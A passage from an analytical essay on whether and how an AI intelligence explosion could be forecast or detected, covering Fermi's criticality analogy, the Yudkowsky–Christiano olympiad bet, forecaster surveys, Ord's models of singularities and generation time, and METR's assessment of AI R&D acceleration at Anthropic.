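Measurements inside one company might miss the threshold. Suppose two equally placed companies each have a value of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published ideas and tools. Together they have a value of 1.1, which is enough to sustain the process, although neither company could sustain it alone.

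The model implies an equivalent of Fermi's plot. If *R*_AI is below 1, a steady outside push to research has a final effect proportional to 1/(1 − *R*_AI). Researchers who could apply the same push at several stages of AI development, and measure its full effect each time, could in principle plot the inverse of that effect and extrapolate. Nobody has done anything like this. Burtsev says that current tests measure parts of the loop, such as how well AI writes research code, but not how much a better AI raises the productivity of work on its successor. Two economists who helped derive a closely related threshold also complain, in a note published by METR (2026), that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways.

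AI research therefore meets Fermi's conditions only in part. Weaker systems come first, and people can measure some of what those systems contribute. But the proposed law is untested, and like the list of reactions for Castle Bravo, it may leave something out. It is also harder to wait for measurements to settle. Close to criticality, Fermi's pile took hours to settle after a small change, and in Burtsev's model the response to a push also slows down near the threshold. Fermi could leave the pile alone overnight, and *k* would be practically the same in the morning. AI companies keep changing their models, data and computing power, so *R*_AI could move past 1 while researchers were still waiting for the last measurement to settle.

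## Checking a forecast of an event that happens once

The usual ways of checking a forecast need many cases, and there will be at most one AI takeoff. Someone who forecasts it therefore can't check their work as Fermi could, by comparing each forecast with the next morning's neutron count.

A single outcome can prove a forecast false only if the forecast gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. If a forecaster gives a sudden takeoff by 2035 a 10 per cent chance, either outcome is consistent with the forecast. Weather forecasts are easier to check because forecasters make a new one every day. If it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, people have good reason to trust their probabilities.

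A single outcome can still shift the odds between rival forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a sudden takeoff within a certain period, and a second gives 50 per cent. If the period passes without one, the result favours the first forecaster by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. This figure is the likelihood ratio: the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who started at even odds would end up 64 per cent confident in the first forecaster, a small change after so many years of waiting. A sudden takeoff would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

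### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that there can be no scientific law of historical development. A law covers every case of some kind, and scientists test it on new cases. Human history is a single process, so even an accurate description of its course describes only one case. No one could predict from watching a single caterpillar that it would become a butterfly. A long trend can't replace a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

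If Popper is right, neither "takeoffs are gradual" nor "takeoffs are sudden" could be a tested law. But a unique event can result from mechanisms that operate many times, and Popper accepted that people can test those mechanisms. Nobody had built a working reactor before 1942, but neutrons had already split uranium in all of Fermi's smaller piles. Similarly, researchers can test whether extra staff make up for scarce computing power long before anyone automates AI research. Their forecast can still be wrong if they leave out a mechanism, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.

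Popper also argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of the kind of overlooked insight Yudkowsky expects. But people may be able to forecast how fast a technology will improve without knowing which discoveries will improve it.

### Testing old trends on later data

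A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at some past date, then scored against what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used hindcasts in *How predictable is technological progress?* to test a simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies. The method assumes that a technology's cost will keep changing at its past average rate.

These rates differ greatly. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond found that such trends are usually consistent enough to be useful. Using data on all the technologies, they calculated about a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For several decades, experts who relied on their own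 judgement underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

In their basic model, the logarithm of cost, *y*, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Each shock permanently moves the starting point for later years, so errors accumulate. Suppose the shocks have standard deviation *K* and the forecaster estimates μ from *m* past yearly changes. The error in a forecast *h* years ahead then has variance

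*K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Many of the cost records contain only 15 or 20 data points. The table's example uses *m* = 15 and *K* = 0.15 for a technology whose cost has been falling by 10 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | factor of 1.2 |
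| 5 | 1.7-fold | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.9-fold | factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | 8.2-fold | factor of 2.8 |

After 20 years, the cost would therefore probably have fallen by a factor of between 3 and 23. To match the forecast errors they found in practice, Farmer and Lafond also had to assume that part of each shock carries over into the next year, which makes long-range forecasts even less certain.

Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden breaks in a trend. They say that several occurred in their data, but that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring about ordinary progress, but their data cover too few years to show much about how often very large jumps occur. If each of the 53 records covers 15 to 20 years, together they cover roughly 800 to 1,060 years. At AI Impacts' rate of one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend, all those records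 together would be expected to contain about one such jump, and there is a 35 to 45 per cent chance that they would contain none.

The formula can't provide the missing probability. In the example above, a century's progress in one year would be a shock of about 70 standard deviations, which is practically impossible if shocks follow a normal distribution, as the basic model assumes. That result comes from the assumption, not from observation. Hindcasts are more informative about a sudden takeoff when the data include a major change. The data on world output do, and the accelerating curve put the doubling that ended in 1765 about 165 years too late.

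### The olympiad bet

Another indirect test is to compare what rival views predict about earlier events. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one such event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The olympiad is a two-day, six-problem contest for the best young mathematicians, and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as over 16 per cent, though he later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16. Christiano also gave an AI about a 20 per cent chance of winning bronze or silver, and a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem.

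He later spelled out the terms in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and solve enough of that year's problems, with no partial credit. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver, but took two to three days. A year later, the company's Gemini model solved five within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs but did not examine the system, so the claim that it met the time limit depends on the company's word. OpenAI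 also announced a gold-level result. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under contest rules, without tools or the internet.

Yudkowsky won the bet. According to a reader's comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had set beforehand.

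Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The table shows how much this should change the beliefs of someone who thinks their forecasts fairly represent their views of AI.

| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

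Someone who started at even odds should now be about 67 per cent confident in Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky would have to win five independent bets like this one to move that person from 50 per cent to over 95.

Even 67 per cent is probably too high. One reader thought the ratio should be about 1.05, which would move even odds only to 51 per cent, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable not to update much. He had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He says this change was not really about forecasting AI, since he had seen no new AI results that week. He did think that progress in mathematical AI over the next four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

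### What the gold medal says about takeoff

Before the result, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. If he gave gold an 8 per cent chance, half of that, 4 percentage points, had to come from cases where a hard takeoff was coming. He must then have thought gold had about a 13 per cent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and a 6 per cent chance if it wasn't. A failure to win gold would have lowered his 30 per cent only to about 28. So only a gold medal, which he thought unlikely, could have changed his estimate much.

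His planned update is surprisingly large, because he also listed several parts of the dispute that the question hardly tested. Olympiad results had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about progress in fields where many had. Such AI also had little economic value, so it could not test his claim that investors would pay for weaker systems first. He and Yudkowsky even favoured similar methods for building it.

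Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the 2025 problems were unusual. The American team's coach rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. The coach rated the sixth problem 50, a level that only two others had reached in that time. The models had just enough points for gold, so a more typical set of problems might have changed the result of the bet even with the same models.

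Epoch AI also points out that AI had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from a similar American competition, a result Google announced in May 2025. At the olympiad, the models mainly improved in reliability, since they had only one submission and made no logical errors in five proofs. AI had earned silver in 2024 and solved a harder problem by May, so the last steps towards gold look fairly gradual. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the gold medal a higher probability, but the medal is better evidence that mathematical AI was advancing quickly than that AI makes sudden jumps.

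### Judging forecasters by their records

Even if people can't score a forecast of takeoff, they can score the forecaster's predictions on other questions. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and thirty happen, there is good reason to distrust that person's next 10 per cent forecast. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments or on public forecasting sites.

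A good forecasting record shows that someone weighs ordinary evidence well. It is less reassuring when they forecast a process that has never happened, because they can't look up how often similar things happened before. A specialist may know more about the mechanism but have no comparable record. Sarma and colleagues say there are still too few forecasts about general AI with known outcomes to check how well people's probabilities match events.

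The survey medians are also a poor basis for judging whether a takeoff would last one year or five. In the survey of AI researchers described above, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before, and the date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Some change was reasonable because AI had advanced a great deal in that year, but Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

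Detailed scenarios can be easier to check. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes both an intelligence explosion and the events leading up to it. People can compare the early events with what happened on the same dates. Good matches would support the forecast of how fast AI improves while people still do most of the research. The later part depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development, so even if every early prediction came true, that would be little evidence of how long the explosion would last.

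### Forecasts that depend on an earlier result

Conditional forecasts connect takeoff to something people might observe sooner. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast, and how particular test results would change their answers.

The researchers measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger computers and better methods. If a new model used twice the computing power and its methods needed half as much of it as before to reach the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. In the survey, progress counted as three times as fast if effective compute grew in some two-year period before 2029 by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018.

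| Median probability that progress becomes three times as fast | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement because the superforecasters moved towards the specialists. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, they thought this test result was about 2.5 times as likely if progress was going to speed up this much as if it wasn't. Both groups thought that AI beating people on METR's day-long research tasks would be weak evidence of a speed-up, since many of them already expected it to happen by 2027. Forecasts like these are useful because they identify a better test before anyone knows the result.

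The survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The specialists' median estimate was above 18 per cent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Most specialists thought such an acceleration implied human-level general AI. The superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects.

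If one of these events happened, the likelihood ratio would favour the specialists by at least 36 to 1. If it didn't happen, the ratio would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to 1. Strong evidence would arrive only with the event that people wanted to prepare for. METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the groups were small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. More generally, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs.

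### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Some people think the history of AI already counts heavily against an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed one in the sixty years since Good described it, and argues that this absence "demands a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about a near-term AI catastrophe.

This update depends on the likelihood ratio. Good's argument applies once a machine surpasses people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in those sixty years. Whether people accepted or rejected the argument, they should have expected no explosion before such a machine existed, so the ratio is close to 1. The record is evidence against predictions that such a machine would arrive early, including Good's.

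El Louadi's argument is stronger if an explosion was equally likely every year. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that every possible value was equally plausible at the start. After sixty years without an explosion, it gives a 10/71, or 14 per cent, chance of one in the next ten. But spending on AI research has grown quickly. El Louadi puts annual spending at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2.2 years. If the chance depends on money spent rather than years passed, the same rule gives about a 50 per cent chance of an explosion before total spending to date doubles, which would take only about another 2.2 years at that rate. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, and they differ so much because the rule contains no information about what would cause an explosion.

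As more direct evidence, El Louadi also says that people devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. This is good evidence that no explosion had begun by November 2025. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because AI that does a small share of research would have little effect on the total even if an explosion came later.

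His other evidence is less convincing. He cites the smooth fall in models' prediction errors as they grew larger, but Ganguli and colleagues found that particular skills can still appear abruptly. He also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum.

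### Rival readings of history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology changes history, rather than about the technology itself. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps differ over whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what path technological progress usually takes. In the strong form of each camp's view, the conclusion is practically certain; in the weak form, it is a matter of probability.

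Fisher and Severini's examples show how much a forecast can depend on the forecaster's reading of history. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that any one technology eventually levels off, but thinks a new one then takes over, so that progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Adams's forecast had not come true by its 2025 deadline. Kurzweil's theory is harder to test before the mid-2040s, because it already predicts that individual technologies will slow down.

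The thesis is about whether AI will transform society, but it also explains part of the dispute over speed. Christiano and Hanson start from how inventions usually develop, whereas Yudkowsky gives more weight to human evolution and doubts that the usual pattern applies. The gap over extreme events in METR's survey remained even when everyone assumed the same rapid progress, so it also seems to reflect a disagreement about how the world responds to new technology.

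But METR's survey also counts against the thesis. The two groups nearly agreed about faster AI progress once they imagined a particular test result, which suggests that missing evidence mattered more on this question than their different views of history. In the discussion with Yudkowsky and Christiano, Rob Bensinger made a related point about a hypothetical undiscovered algorithm that reasons about science as well as people do without enormous computing power. Whether one exists is a fact about the physical world and doesn't depend on the usual effect of inventions. History can help people estimate the chance that it exists, but research could eventually show whether it does.

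### Questions that would divide the views

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a bet on economic growth, which is closer to their dispute than an olympiad medal. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25 per cent chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the world ended before those four years could happen. One possible sign of this was a jump in growth from less than 10 per cent one year to 50 per cent the next. Christiano found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

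It would be more useful to check at an earlier stage, when AI does half the work of AI research. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar point as a trigger for revising long timelines. If AI takes over half the researchers' tasks at almost no cost, the researchers can spend twice as much time on the rest. On Christiano's view, progress should be clearly faster by then. Someone who thinks scarce computing power strictly limits research should expect almost no change, either then or after AI takes over the remaining tasks. Supporters of each view would commit themselves by writing down in advance how much faster they expect progress to be.

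Yudkowsky could accept either result, because the threshold he expects might lie further ahead. To commit himself, he would have to say how often he expects smaller jumps before then. Suppose he gave a 30 per cent chance, and Christiano a 5 per cent chance, that some broad measure of ability would jump by three years' worth of progress before AI does half of the research. A jump would then favour Yudkowsky by 6 to 1, and no jump would favour Christiano by about 1.4 to 1. Neither man has agreed to these numbers. They would also have to agree beforehand on the measure, the earlier trend and the judge. Even the olympiad bet left unclear for years whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year.

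## What early growth data can and cannot reveal

If everyone agreed on a measure of AI and recorded it carefully, they might hope to predict an explosion from the shape of the growth curve, without any bets between experts. The table compares three curves that start at 1 and meet again in year 3. One has a constant growth rate, one has a growth rate that rises by the same amount every year, and one follows 1/(1 − *t*/10), where *t* is time in years.

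| Year | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.28 |
| Steadily rising growth rate | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.93 | 2.74 | 4.10 | 5.10 |
| 1/(1 − *t*/10) | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 10.00 | infinite |

The curve 1/(1 − *t*/10) becomes infinite at year 10, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The constant-rate curve stays within 2 per cent of it for the first three years, but by year 9 the two differ by a factor of about 3.4. The curve with a steadily rising growth rate stays within about 0.2 per cent of it for the first three years, yet never becomes infinite.

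Perfect data would separate the curves early. The curve 1/(1 − *t*/10) grows by 11.1 per cent in the first year, 12.5 in the second and 14.3 in the third, while the constant-rate curve grows by 12.6 per cent every year. But if each measurement has a typical error of 2 per cent, each yearly growth rate has an error of about 3 percentage points, which is about as large as the whole rise over those three years. The difference is obvious by year 7, but that is only three years before the first curve becomes infinite.

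### Singularities fitted to real data

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this accelerating kind to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). Demographers called the exercise a senseless use of mathematics. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) defends it, arguing that the infinite value indicates a coming change in how the system behaves and should not be taken literally. This reading is sensible, but it makes the forecast much weaker because the change can come long before the predicted date. World population growth began to slow in the 1960s, more than fifty years before that date.

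Even the date of a takeoff is hard to estimate from growth records. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that many different curves fit such records almost equally well, with errors that differ by at most a few per cent.

Hyperinflation is another example, in which prices rise faster and faster because people who expect inflation raise their own prices. Earlier researchers had fitted seven hyperinflations with an exponential of an exponential, which grows enormously but never becomes infinite. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou instead fitted curves with a singularity, a point in time at which the curve becomes infinite. They found excellent agreement for four of the seven countries, including Germany in the early 1920s. According to them, the two kinds of curve are practically indistinguishable until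 the time left before the singularity is about as short as one step of the process, and they expect governments to step in somewhat earlier than that.

There is a similar disagreement about AI data, except that the rival curve levels off. METR's time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time, had grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The S-curve had a smaller error than METR's exponential, but they warn that the errors aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They also accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve. METR's later results favour continued growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and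 validity of AI time horizons*, use results up to May 2026 and do not dispute that the growth was exponential.

Ge and colleagues also make a more general point that later data hasn't overturned. They suggest that AI improved first through larger models and then through training in step-by-step reasoning, with each method's gains following an S-curve. If these gains multiply, their product can look exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. A smooth past trend is then little evidence of whether the next method will arrive in time to continue it.

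### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that clear evidence of acceleration would not show that growth was heading for a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year, but it would remain finite at every later date.

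In the basic model of a software intelligence explosion, capability grows at a rate proportional to a fixed power of its present level. Any growth faster than exponential then ends in a singularity. Ord allows for any relation between capability *A* and its rate of growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*).

A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The time to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is therefore

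∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

There is a singularity if *f*(*A*) stays positive and this total is finite.

If successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take two years in total. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, the total time grows without limit. In this second case, ten doublings take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take about 14.4. Each doubling is faster than the last in both cases, and the first two take the same time, so someone who had observed only those two could not tell the cases apart.

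If *f*(*A*) is proportional to *A* log *A*, doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers help one another slightly, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He accepts that, in continuous models, only a narrow range of relations lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and that duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth out of that range.

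The outcome depends on *f* at every level that AI has yet to reach, and nobody knows *f*, whereas Fermi knew the law that governed his pile. Weak returns at one stage can delay a singularity without preventing it, and strong returns now don't guarantee strong returns later. Ord therefore treats a measurement of *r* over a limited range as evidence rather than proof, with a value above 1 favoring an explosion and a value below 1 counting against it.

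### Generation time

Ord thinks people should track the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until someone has trained it. If every generation takes six months, there are only four in two years. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains are.

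A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about the subject in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over all chip development. They finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and infinitely many doublings within four years. When generation times shrink this quickly, even a small fixed gain in each round produces a singularity, but if they shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, no finite gain per round is large enough.

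The doubling time can be misleading. Suppose successive six-month rounds bring twofold, fourfold, and sixteenfold gains. The average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, while the generation time stays at six months. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might forecast a singularity that the fixed generation time rules out.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. Any delay prevents a singularity, but growth can still be extreme. With a three-month delay and an *r* of about 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a total gain of 100-fold becomes 10,000-fold about six months later.

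Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing new chip-making machines can take decades. The faster cycles change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for a model's main training and its later training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

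If generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, he thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

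An observer could overestimate or underestimate a takeoff, depending on when they measured it. If they fitted a curve while the growth rate was rising, they might forecast a singularity just before growth settled at a constant rate. If they began recording only after that, they would see steady exponential growth and might conclude that nothing unusual was happening, even though an explosion was under way.

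### The choice of measure

The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the units. If chess programs gain 50 rating points a year, their ratings rise in a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 33 per cent a year. Ord thinks it is unsettled which scale is the natural one.

General measures of AI have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, into one capability score per model, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models' scores rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Under the paper's conversion from scores to METR's time horizons, this is equivalent to horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year.

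A change of scale can therefore create or remove an acceleration. It is less likely to create or remove a singularity, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But Ord warns that a narrow measure can become infinite while AI remains limited in other ways. Suppose an AI makes one mistake an hour, and engineers cut the rate by 0.1 mistakes an hour each year until it reaches zero in year 10. The average number of hours between mistakes then follows the curve from the start of this section, 1/(1 − *t*/10). The infinite value in year 10 only means that the AI has become perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

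METR's time horizon is one such measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do METR's kinds of computer task perfectly at any length. Ord points out that such an AI might still be poor at learning from experience, learning from few examples or thinking creatively, because METR's tasks don't test these abilities. METR also could not observe anything close to an infinite horizon, since its longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

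Equal multiples on this scale don't always represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a constant pace would appear to speed up in the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards. METR also had no valid human timings for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

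### How much data a detector would need

Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could notice an explosion if discoveries arrived at random. In their model, each discovery multiplies AI's capability by the same factor, and higher capability brings the next discovery sooner on average. They illustrate this with the central values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

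The observer has to decide whether growth is steady, with discoveries arriving at the same average rate, or explosive, with the rate rising by a fixed factor after each discovery. To make this as easy as they can, Li and colleagues assume that the observer sees every discovery and knows both the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. The table gives the smallest number of discoveries that keeps the chance of a wrong decision below 5 per cent in either case. The last three columns assume that an explosion is under way.

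| Each discovery multiplies capability by | Discoveries required | Average months until then | Capability by then | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.3 |

If progress comes from many small discoveries, random delays average out and an observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time still ahead, but if it comes from a few large ones, a single unusually short or long wait can hide the acceleration until the explosion is nearly over. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the size of a discovery in the model doesn't correspond to anything people have measured.

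Weaker accelerations take more discoveries to detect, but the number rises less than proportionally. When accelerations are small, detecting one an eighth as strong takes about four times as many discoveries. This is because the gap between the arrival rates with and without acceleration widens with every discovery, so later discoveries provide more evidence.

Real observers would do worse. They don't know the starting rate, and Li and colleagues suspect this would increase the number of discoveries required by about 60 per cent. They also don't know when an acceleration might begin, and testing again after each discovery would produce more false alarms. Counting discoveries is difficult too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI, and three were taken down a day later because of a sign error.

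Waiting also doesn't make the forecast date more precise relative to the time left. If each discovery doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time and has a 90 per cent chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times it. That range is about 10 to 32 months when a doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, and about 2 to 7 months when it is expected to take one. The upper end is still more than three times the lower end, because each discovery speeds up all the later ones by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole. Fermi's forecasts of the critical layer, by contrast, became more accurate as his pile grew.

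Li and colleagues calculate that to be 95 per cent sure of completing a twelve-month response in time, people would have to begin while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. Their example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for that level of confidence.

All this assumes the observer knows *r*, and not knowing it adds much more uncertainty. For one published range of *r*, Li and colleagues get a 74 per cent chance that it is above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, because the model leaves out limits on data and computing power and assumes returns never change.

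### Acting on weak evidence

People can act sensibly on evidence that is too weak to prove anything. A test result that favours an explosion by 3 to 1 should raise someone's confidence in one from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. That might not justify stopping AI research, but it could easily justify closer monitoring. Better measurements of the inputs would also help, starting with the growth rate of software efficiency, as Tadepalli recommends. Ord also recommends examining whether returns are rising or falling and how much further generation times could shrink.

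Ho and colleagues used simulated benchmark results to test an alarm for accelerations in AI progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Even if the alarm never missed a real acceleration, a warning would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it had not. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a warning as a reason to investigate further.

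On real data, the same method finds a break in April 2024, after which capability scores rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set. They link the faster progress to models trained to reason step by step, a change that does not require AI to be improving itself. An alarm of this kind can show that progress has sped up, but it cannot identify the cause.

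A speed-up can also be dangerous without a singularity, and someone who looked only for signs of a singularity would miss it. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then speeds it up no further. The growth curve keeps its old shape, but each year brings as much progress as a decade did before. Safety research and public debate would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

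This kind of change should be easier to notice than the early part of a singularity, because the trend suddenly steepens. But in simulations by Ho and colleagues, larger accelerations took almost as long to detect as a doubling. If people took two months to notice a tenfold acceleration, AI would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in 20 months.

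## What has been measured inside AI companies

People outside an AI company can look for an acceleration only in its released models, which may be months behind the ones its researchers use. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine unreleased models too. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three METR employees working full time. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined test scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, and records of how much code the teams wrote and how much they used AI. It published its findings on 5 November.

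METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR had reasons to expect less, since new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably need remarkable growth in something else. The team still disagrees, though most of those who worked on the project now accept a figure of about two. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

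### A bend in the scores

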